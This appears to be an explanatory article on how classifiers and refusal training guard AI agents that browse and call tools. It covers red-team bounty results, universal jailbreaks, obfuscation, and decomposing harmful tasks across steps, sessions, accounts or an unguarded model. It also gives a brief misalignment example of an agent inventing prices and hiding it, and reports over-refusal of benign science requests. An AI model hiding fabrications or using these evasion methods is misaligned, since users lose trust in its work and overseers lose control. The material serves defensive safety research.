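# How conversation-level safeguards hold up when AI models browse the web and call tools

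## What conversation-level safeguards read and what an agent does outside their view

Conversation-level safeguards check the text passing between a person and an AI language model. Developers use two main kinds. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. A classifier is a separate model that scores text (or, in newer designs, another model's internal activity) for forbidden content and can block it. Both kinds developed alongside chatbots, where nearly everything worth checking is in the person's message and the model's answer.

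Language models now also work as agents, calling a tool such as a web search or a command line, reading the result, and repeating this until the task is finished. Most of the text in this process passes between the model and other programs, and the user may never look at it. So someone seeking harmful help might get it even if none of the messages a classifier reads look harmful.

### How a safeguard stops a reply

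Refusal training acts inside the model, which the developer rewards for declining requests it ought to decline. In the older form, the model in effect judges the intent behind a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's newer method, which judges the answer instead. It penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards help, including indirect help such as pointing to a safer alternative. The change matters most for dual-use requests, where the same help serves legitimate and harmful ends. A model that cannot tell whether a nurse or a poisoner is asking can still answer in general terms and leave out the working details. However, *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which compares a model's answers across matched versions of one task, found that minor rewording could flip the model's behaviour.

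A model can give this kind of refusal whenever it is writing, from the first sentence of a chat to the twentieth step of an agent run. The model also receives the tool traffic, which a classifier receives only if someone routes it there. Whether the model uses that traffic is less certain. Refusal transfer, meaning whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses to carry it out with tools, has to be measured.

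Classifiers run outside the model. An early public example, Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023), is a language model that sorts both user prompts and model responses into risk categories. An input classifier checks the prompt and can block a reply before it begins, while an output classifier checks the response and can stop it partway through if it runs as the model writes.

Developers teach a classifier what to forbid through its training data. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a public summary of one such method, describes a written list of rules (recipes for mustard are fine, recipes for mustard gas are not) from which a model generates thousands of example prompts and answers. The research paper behind it, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), pairs an input classifier with a streaming output classifier, partly so that the input classifier can catch attempts to get around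 the output classifier. The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a domain.

The pair of classifiers leaves a gap, because a reply can look harmless alone but be harmful when read with its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply and the prompt together. It first assesses the prompt alone, then scores the reply in small batches of tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), taking the prompt into account. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, found the exchange classifier harder to get past.

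Reading every exchange with a large classifier is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap filter in front and sent only suspicious exchanges on to the costly one. In the final version the filter is a linear probe, which reads no text at all. At each token position $t$ it computes

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ stands for the activations (numbers the main model computes anyway while writing), $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. During training they averaged the raw score over a window of consecutive tokens, so that one odd token would not raise an alarm. The activations at position $t$ depend on everything the model has read up to that point. In principle, then, a probe could react to a web page that the model fetched ten steps earlier. But the training examples in that work are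 exchanges between a user and an assistant, and nothing guarantees that the probe's judgment carries over to tool traffic.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three kinds of stop by what the programmer receives: a response marked "refusal" when a classifier stops the model, ordinary text when the model itself refuses, and an error code when an input check fails. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can stop the model before any output or partway through, and the response usually names a policy area such as biological or cyber harm. The same page warns that benign cybersecurity work can also trigger the classifier. The share of harmless activity that a safeguard wrongly flags is its false positive rate, which limits how much a developer can reasonably block.

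### One run of an agent, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to use public web pages to compile a report on the European electric bicycle market, with a table of prices by country.

The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, lists the prompt's contents as general instructions, the available tools, a description of the working environment, and finally the user's own message. Together these make up the context, which is all the text a model instance can read at one moment.

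To plan, the model writes reasoning about which countries to cover and which retailers and trade bodies to look up. In Codex, this reasoning reaches the user's machine as a summary and an encrypted block, so software there can read only the summary.

The model starts a search with a **tool call**, a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments, here the search words. The call goes to the harness, and the user might not see it.

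The harness runs the search, appends the result to the context, and queries the model again. Text written by strangers is now in the context with the user's instruction. The model may open pages and receive results this way hundreds of times (Bolin's figure) before it responds to the user. When the context fills up, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns in its agent toolkit documentation that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. A monitor that reads only the current context would lose them too.

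The agent writes a short program that converts the prices to euros and saves a spreadsheet. Bolin points out that a software agent's main product is often the code it writes or edits, and the closing message is then only a notice that the work is complete. If the program saves the spreadsheet and prints nothing back, the contents may never pass through the model.

The agent starts a subagent for the German market, which is another model instance with its own limited context. Unless the subagent is a copy of the main conversation, its only information about what the user said comes from the main agent's instructions. Anthropic presents this as a way to keep the main context small, because the subagent's tool calls and results stay in its own context and only its final message returns. The subagent may read forty pages and send the main agent one paragraph.

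The loop ends when the model writes its final answer, a message without a tool call. It might say, "The report and the price table are in your folder," and add a line or two on the main findings.

The full record of such a run is its trajectory. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a model to judge agents, writes it as

$$\tau = (u, \mathcal{T}, \{(a_t, o_t)\}_{t=1}^{L})$$

with $u$ for the user's request, $\mathcal{T}$ for the tools on offer, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation that comes back, and $L$ for the number of steps. An input classifier gets $u$ and an output classifier gets the closing message. In a plain chat there are no tool steps and the two classifiers between them cover everything. In a run of 200 steps there are 400 further pieces of text.

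### Where content can sit

The table sets out what each safeguard reads by design. Individual products add checks of their own.

| Place | In the bicycle report | Does the model see it, so that refusal training could act? | Do input, output or exchange classifiers read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | The request for a report | Yes | Yes: input and exchange classifiers |
| Visible answer | The closing message | Yes, the model writes it | Yes: output and exchange classifiers |
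| Reasoning | Notes on which retailers to check | Yes, the model writes it | Only if the developer includes it; a probe can score the activity behind it |
| Tool-call argument | The search words | Yes, the model writes it | Only with a check on tool calls |
| Tool result | The text of a retailer's page | Yes, at the next step | Only with a check on tool results |
| File or program output | The finished spreadsheet | Only the parts that the model wrote or that return as a tool result | No, unless a tool check or a file scan covers it |
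| Subagent context | The German pages | The subagent does; the main agent sees only its final message | Only if the classifiers run on the subagent too |
| Another session or account | A related request last week | No, unless the product carries memory over | No |

The case in the last row requires a different kind of tool, a stateful monitor, which keeps information from earlier steps, sessions or accounts and judges it together. Without one, a user can get around the safeguards through decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

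For the rows that depend on an extra check, someone has to choose to add it. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry service attach classifiers at four points (user input, tool call, tool response, output). In one example from its documentation, the customer sets a violence filter on the input and the output but not on the tools, so what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns go unscanned. Microsoft has also published a specification with eight such points, including one just before each call to the model, where a policy can inspect the whole context. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an input check in its developer toolkit runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output check only for the agent that produces the final output, so a subagent in the middle gets neither. In general, a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it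 sits. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tested this rule in *guardscope* by comparing the logs of several control systems with what the operating system recorded.

Moving an existing classifier to a new point may not be enough. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues that Llama Guard and its successors moderate content without assessing what actions do, so their verdict on a command that erases a disk depends on the surrounding words rather than on the fact that the command can't be undone. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a guard that reads the tool record but gives its verdict just before the final reply, because checking each of several hundred calls would slow the agent too much. Such a guard can keep a harmful answer from the user, but it acts too late to stop the agent from saving a file on the user's machine.

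### Misuse, prompt injection and misalignment

Much of the work on guarding agents addresses problems other than a malicious user, so it is easy to assume a safeguard covers more than it was designed for. Misuse means the user wants something harmful and the model provides it. For example, a user might have the agent from the bicycle report use its tools to piece together someone's private life. Prompt injection means a third party plants instructions in something the agent reads. A retailer's page might carry hidden text telling the agent to send the user's files elsewhere. Misalignment means the model acts against its user's wishes without an outsider telling it to. It might invent the Portuguese prices and hide that it did so.

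In prompt injection and misalignment the user is an ally. Under misuse the user is the adversary, and defences that lean on the user's judgment fall away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety document for an early browsing agent, shows this in its summary of precautions. Asking the user to confirm an action appears there against prompt injection and against the agent's own mistakes. It does not appear against harmful requests, and rightly, since the person making the request would click yes. (A "watch mode", which pauses the agent when the user looks away, appears against all of them. It is hard to see what it does about a user who is watching with approval, beyond slowing things down.)

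Automated guards can have the same blind spot. One check in *MAS-Guard* (2026) tests whether the user's intent supports an action that changes something, which it does when the user is the one misusing the agent. *SafeHarness* (2026) first has a judge model assess whether a tool call is safe, which could catch a harmful request. If the result is uncertain, however, a follow-up question allows only two answers, legitimate user intent or an injected instruction, and a call that a malicious user requested fits neither. Anthropic's toolkit scans a subagent's final message for text that imitates system markers and flags or neutralises that text without removing or rewording anything, so a harmful report in plain prose passes through unchanged.

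Safeguards designed to catch harmful requests can also miss prompt injection and misalignment. An input classifier that reads the request for a bicycle report finds nothing wrong with it, and the planted instruction arrives several steps later in a tool result. Refusal training relies on the model's own dispositions, which are in doubt when the concern is misalignment. One guard can cover more than one problem if it checks for each. The guard in *ToolSafe* (2026) first predicts whether the user's request is harmful, then whether the proposed action is linked to a third-party attack, and finally whether the action is safe.

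For misuse, the open question is what safeguards that judge conversations miss when the model works as an agent, and how much that matters. An unread tool result may contain only what anyone could find with a search engine. The uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do without it, is then small. It is larger if the agent uses a few hundred unread steps to do work the attacker never had the skill to do. A monitor that read every step would also have to read other users' harmless activity, such as checking bicycle prices, and would wrongly flag some of it.

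## How well classifiers guard conversations

Most public testing of classifiers has used plain conversation, where a person tries to get forbidden answers out of a model. Anthropic has invited outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers several times, usually offering money, and has published the results. The forbidden answers concerned all or some of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

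### The first generation

Anthropic trained its 2025 classifiers on machine-written examples, which it translated into other languages and rewrote in the style of known jailbreaks to vary how the same content was worded. Anthropic's 2025 summary reports an automated test in which 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

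Human attackers adapt to a defence, unlike ready-made prompts. In a two-month bounty on an earlier prototype, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. None found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days, but over the last two days four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

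The attackers had two advantages that week. They could see at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who keep triggering them.

### Disguise, and what it costs the attacker

Cunningham and colleagues later found two weaknesses in pairing separate input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text, and the model puts them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could interpret it without the prompt.

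The exchange classifier helped against both disguised answers and scattered requests. The prompt often explains a disguised answer, and a scattered request becomes easier to recognise once the model starts reassembling it. Cunningham and colleagues gave the exchange classifier no special training for this. They applied their existing input classifier to the prompt and answer together, so much of the gain presumably came from the added context. Some may have come from the classifier's size, since it replaced a smaller output classifier.

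Disguising a request also makes the model's answers less accurate, because a model that must decode a question and encode its answer has less capacity left for the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when they asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. With four options per question, guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. The researchers worry about the gap between the two attacks, since an attacker can keep looking for a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

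### Making the exchange classifier affordable

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. A cheap filter was then placed in front of it, making a two-stage cascade. The filter never refuses anything itself, so it can tolerate more false alarms. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

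Training the linear probe, which is the filter in the final system, raised an awkward problem. Each training exchange carries a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before the model has finished writing. Many harmful exchanges open exactly like harmless ones. A standard training penalty would push the probe towards a 50% verdict on the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the penalty at each position $t$ by

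$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's raw score, averaged over recent tokens, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Low-scoring positions, such as an innocent opening, hardly count. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should when a single flag can end the reply.

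On about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, the probe alone almost matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Its errors also overlapped less with that classifier's than the errors of two separate classifiers did with each other, which makes the two worth combining. Once the probe's score passes a threshold, the separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system blends their raw scores:

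$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with the system would require roughly 1% more computation.

### What the red-teamers found

For each version, Anthropic gave participants eight target questions on CBRN weapons and asked for a strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

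Language models graded the answers. A model without safeguards first answered each question, and the pipeline used its answers to build a rubric listing the points a useful answer should contain. An attack passed a question if its answer met at least half as many of those points as the unguarded model's did. The instructions in the 2025 research paper also told the grader to look for technical depth and concrete steps, and to consider whether an incomplete answer still made significant progress. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes more than five of the eight questions.

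| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
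| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers passed all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the attackers' estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. In about 1,736 hours of testing, no attack on the final system passed all eight.

These counts are very small. If the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable and every query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 finds about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives a firmer comparison, with 8 finds in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If they were all equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the newer systems' favour a little less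 than one time in twenty. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to beat, but "about half the rate" is a loose estimate, and the data can't rank the three newer systems against each other.

The campaigns also differed in ways that could bias the comparison in either direction. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants sample questions with their rubrics. These changes should have made attacking easier, in which case the improvement is larger than the table shows. But Anthropic also paid less than before for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that passed six or seven.

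The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and amounts to one query in 2,000. It includes any harmful queries that the system rightly flagged, so the share of queries wrongly refused is at most 0.05%. But most people never ask about toxins or viruses, so this average is a poor guide to how often a working biologist gets blocked. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

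### Attackers with more access

In the bounty, no single attack on the two-stage cascade got answers to all eight questions, but bounty participants are not the strongest attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Government testers had also found universal jailbreaks in earlier versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) unguarded models to practise on, internal documentation and the classifiers' scores. In response to one of their universal jailbreaks, Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of patching that one vulnerability. In February 2026,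 UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, and recommended monitoring for patterns across many interactions.

A real attacker would lack much of that help, and the effort a jailbreak takes matters. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A safeguard that takes an expert weeks to beat may be as good as a perfect one against a lone amateur, but it may not be against a well-funded group.

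### Tests of questions and tests of tasks

All of Anthropic's counts above concern answers to questions. That is a sensible way to test whether a person can get a recipe, but it can't show what happens when an agent searches the web, writes and runs code, and corrects its own mistakes over hundreds of steps. The harmful product may then be a file or a change on another computer, with no detailed answer for a grader to score. Cunningham and colleagues also cut the recorded exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens when they compared probes and classifiers, and an agent that reads dozens of web pages can easily exceed that.

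Testing an agent product does not necessarily test how its safeguards hold up when it browses or calls tools. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, which browses and uses tools, but participants won by getting it to answer ten questions from a clean chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered a model inside the company's desktop coding agent, and participants again had to get answers, this time to five questions. When OpenAI (2026) made that bounty an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, it kept a predefined biosafety challenge.

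OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that agent runs should be easier to guard than single questions when the threat is a cyberattack, because serious help takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort multiplies. In a hypothetical example, if a classifier caught each harmful step only 5% of the time, independently of the others, a run of 100 such steps would escape detection about 0.6% of the time ($0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$).

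The argument fails if one jailbreak works on every step, because the misses are then no longer independent. This is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks. It is presumably also why Anthropic's draft severity scale, published alongside details of the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, rates a jailbreak partly by how many distinct tasks it works on. The argument also depends on harmful steps looking harmful, which they don't when an attacker splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

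OpenAI did test the first of these problems with tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, has safeguards that resemble Anthropic's cascade. Fast classifiers, some of which read activations, pass suspicious content to a slower model that reasons about it and can block the response. On deliberately difficult examples, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

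OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks on which an agent may make hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. This suggests that defenders can't count on jailbreaks to make a model much less capable, although Cunningham and colleagues measured heavy losses on science questions. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model initially solved 10% of the tasks. It solved none after OpenAI adjusted the safeguards in response to the attack, but that doesn't show how they would do against a new one.

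UK AISI tested the same safeguards in several rounds before release, and OpenAI patched the problems UK AISI reported. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long agentic tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could see its verdicts in real time. UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI has since described a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, including over longer trajectories.

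## Why a harmful task can leave no harmful message

Red-teamers need jailbreaks because they ask the model openly harmful questions. An attacker may not need a jailbreak if they can divide a harmful task into requests, none of which the classifier forbids.

The argument has four premises:

1. Harm can belong to a combination of steps when no step is harmful alone.
2. A safeguard that scores steps singly sees only the parts.
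3. The parts are often dual use, so ordinary people ask for them too.
4. Blocking all the parts would therefore block legitimate work.

If all four hold, a safeguard that scores each step on its own must either let some harmful tasks through or refuse a lot of honest work. Better training wouldn't fix this, because the text of a step doesn't show what the user will combine it with. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *LLM Censorship*, using the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Honest programmers might want any of the functions in such a program.

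### How well the premises hold

The best-supported claim is that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a minimal example in which a forbidden capability requires two others. Two agents with one each can reach it together, though neither could alone. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) shows that when a combination of the add-on skills that agents load is safe, each skill in it is also safe, but the reverse isn't guaranteed.

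Proofs like these don't establish how common the problem is. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) cite real cases in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. The person who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had reportedly asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. This example is imperfect because the question about explosive targets looks suspicious on its own. People who applied for remote jobs under fake identities are a better example, because they asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as millions of honest applicants do.

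A safeguard that scores each step separately will, almost by definition, miss harm that comes from combining the steps. Other safeguards, such as refusal training and activation probes, could in principle react to the whole task if an attacker asks for all the parts in one conversation. The problem applies fully when the parts are in separate contexts, such as new sessions or the subagents of a single run.

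Even with a complete record, no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can answer the question, but in the worst case it may take impractically long. These are worst-case results, and a monitor could still judge most real runs correctly.

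Brown and colleagues measured how often the parts pass as harmless. They took biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and had a weaker model split them into sub-questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions and 48.3% of the sub-questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% and 42.0%. Splitting helped the attacker a great deal, but more than half of the sub-questions still went unanswered. Brown and colleagues write of the "impossibility" of detecting misuse from individual prompts, but their figures support a weaker claim. Developers can't simply tighten the rules to catch the sub-questions that get through. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes current safeguards as erring in both directions on dual-use requests, refusing legitimate users while answering questions that an attacker can combine.

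The premise about blocking overstates how much harmless use would be lost. A defender can stop a task by blocking any one part the attacker can't do without, preferably the one that ordinary people want least. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, calculated how many harmless requests this would block, using 91 forbidden programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. A defender who always recognised the components could stop every task while blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests. That is a heavy loss for the people who make them, but if these requests made up 1% of all traffic, the overall loss would be below 0.2%. Models wrote the harmless requests, so the 17.5% doesn't measure real demand.

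### What permitted answers leak

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, put the trade-off between safety and usefulness into mathematics. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to force a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak. An inferential adversary only wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question, and any permitted reply that makes the answer clearer will do. They measure the second attacker's gain as impermissible information leakage:

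$$\text{IIL} = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after questioning the model. Because of the leading $p_{\text{after}}$, the same proportional increase scores higher when the attacker ends up nearly certain than when the answer remains a remote suspicion. For example, a ninefold increase from 10% to 90% scores about 2.0 (with natural logarithms), while one from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.02.

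Suppose a filter guarantees that no single reply leaks more than $\varepsilon$ on average, whatever the attacker asks. If the attacker puts $k$ questions in separate contexts, the total leakage is at most

$$k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

where $D_j$ accounts for how reply $j$ depends on the earlier ones. This is an upper limit, and a given attacker may learn much less. But a developer who wants a guarantee has to plan for it. To keep the total below 1 over twenty questions, even with every $D_j$ at zero, the developer must hold each reply to 0.05.

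Glukhov and colleagues' filter returns the real reply with probability $t$ and an empty one otherwise, where $t$ is $\varepsilon$ divided by the most that any single reply could leak, capped at 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the most revealing reply would leak 0.5, then $t = 0.1$, and an honest user gets one real reply in ten. If the developer had to worry about only two questions, $\varepsilon$ could be 0.5 and the honest user would get every real reply. The honest user loses replies because the developer must guard against many questions without knowing which of them belong together.

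They also prove that every filter with this guarantee limits how much an honest user can learn from a reply. The limit is tightest when that user wants the same knowledge as the attacker, so a virologist might lose a lot of useful information, while someone comparing bicycle prices need not. It is hard to see how a developer would compute the worst case over all attackers and all questions, so the theorems are more useful for describing the trade-off than for designing a filter.

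### Adding an unguarded model

An attacker can also use more than one model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a threat model in which the attacker can see all earlier answers, chooses a model and a prompt on each turn, and succeeds by getting an output that meets a fixed test of harmfulness within a set number of turns. A capable model with good refusal training will refuse the harmful task, and a weak model without that training lacks the ability to do it. But many harmful tasks can be split into a hard, harmless part for the capable model and an easy, harmful part for the weak one, so the capable model behaves as its developer intended throughout.

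In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to get models to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and the open model Llama 2 70B succeeded in 43% of cases when used together, but neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone. GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Brown and colleagues express the guarded model's uplift as

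$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the attacker's success rate on a set of tasks $T$ with the guarded model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's rate alone. By this measure Claude 3 Opus added about 41 percentage points to Llama 2 70B, 25 to Mistral 7B and 6 to Mixtral 8x7B, although the two Mistral models did about equally well alone. Jones and colleagues expect combinations to become more dangerous as models improve. That seems right for the success rate. The uplift is less certain, because a better unguarded model also raises the rate that the formula subtracts.

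### Twenty steps from one user

If single steps say little, a monitor can add them up. How much this helps depends on how rare attackers are.

Suppose a monitor sees everything a user does and flags anyone who takes all twenty steps of a known harmful task. Each step is 1.5 times likelier from an attacker than from an ordinary user, and for now the steps are independent of one another within each group. By Bayes' rule,

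$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \prod_{i=1}^{20} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{attacker})}{P(x_i \mid \text{ordinary user})}$$

where $x_i$ stands for step $i$. The twenty factors multiply to $1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}325$, which sounds like overwhelming evidence. But if one user in 100,000 is an attacker, the odds after all twenty steps are only about 3,325 to 100,000, so a flagged user has about a 3% chance of being an attacker. The monitor flags about thirty ordinary users for each attacker.

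With a factor of 2 per step, the product is about 1.05 million and the chance rises to about 91%. A modest difference in how suspicious each step looks can therefore turn a flag that is nearly always wrong into one that is usually right. Even the 3% flag is useful, because a developer could reasonably have someone review thirty-one accounts to find one attacker, though not ban all thirty-one.

The same difficulty is familiar from computer security, where false alarms limit a detector of rare attacks far more than missed attacks do. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, twenty of which come from break-ins. If a detector caught all twenty and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only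 70% of the twenty, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if it raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught all twenty.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in agents, for prompt injection rather than misuse. One detector ranked an attacked run above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but when 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs were attacks, the calculated share of true alerts would be 0.4%. The kind of harmless activity in the test mattered as much as the rarity of attacks. That is a problem for monitoring dual-use work, where harmless activity resembles harmful activity.

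### When the steps depend on one another

The steps in a real task aren't independent. Someone who asks how to set up a server will probably ask how to configure it next, whatever their intentions. The factor for each step should therefore compare how likely an attacker and an ordinary user would each be to take it, given the steps already taken.

Suppose the twenty steps form five routine jobs of four steps each, and everyone who starts a job finishes it. Then only the first step of each job helps distinguish attackers from other users. The product falls from 3,325 to $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, and a flagged user has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being an attacker. A monitor that still multiplied all twenty factors would greatly overestimate that chance.

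Dependence between steps can also help the defender, because ordinary users may do each of the jobs but rarely do all of them. Suppose the first ten steps keep their factor of 1.5, and an attacker is three times as likely as an ordinary user to take each of the last ten, given the earlier steps. The factors then multiply to about 3.4 million, and the chance that the user is an attacker is 97%. When the harm comes from the combination of steps, there is some reason to hope that ordinary users rarely produce that combination. Whether it is rare enough depends on the task, and a developer would need records of ordinary use to find out.

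### When the steps sit in twenty accounts

All of this assumes the monitor can link the twenty steps to one person. If the attacker takes each step from a different account, the monitor can't identify which accounts' evidence to combine, so it has only one factor for each. The attacker now holds twenty of the roughly 100,000 accounts, which helps the defender slightly. But even at a factor of 2, an account that takes one of the steps has only about a 0.04% chance of belonging to the attacker, compared with 91% when one account took all twenty.

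Sun and colleagues prove that the requests alone can't always reveal this. The same traffic could come from one attacker who combines the answers or from separate people who never meet. If nothing visible distinguishes an attacker's request from an ordinary one, and the attacker gets one attempt at each step, the best possible defence leaves the attacker a success rate of

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

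on the task it protects least. $B$ is the number of harmless requests the defender is willing to block, on average. $D$ is the number it would have to block to stop every task, choosing the least-wanted component each time. Halving the attacker's success therefore costs half of $D$.

The defender does much better when honest users keep returning through recognisable accounts and the attacker uses new ones. In the most favourable setup Sun and colleagues tested, an ideal defender stopped every task by blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same components, instead of 17.5%. This advantage shrinks when the attacker can retry. With the defender limited to blocking 1% of harmless requests, the attacker succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts per step and 92% with sixteen. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable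 identity checks or a real cost for opening new accounts. Monitors that group similar requests across accounts, as in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), try to recover some of the missing links between requests.

### What the attacker still has to do

Someone must plan how to split the task and then put the parts back together. In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues assume the attacker knows how to do this, but allow that the model might supply the plan. Sun and colleagues used an open model with its refusals removed. It produced a plan for all 491 tasks, but the parts worked and fitted together for only 262. Each task already listed the two to six outputs it required, so the planner had an easier job than a real attacker would, but it got only one try at each part.

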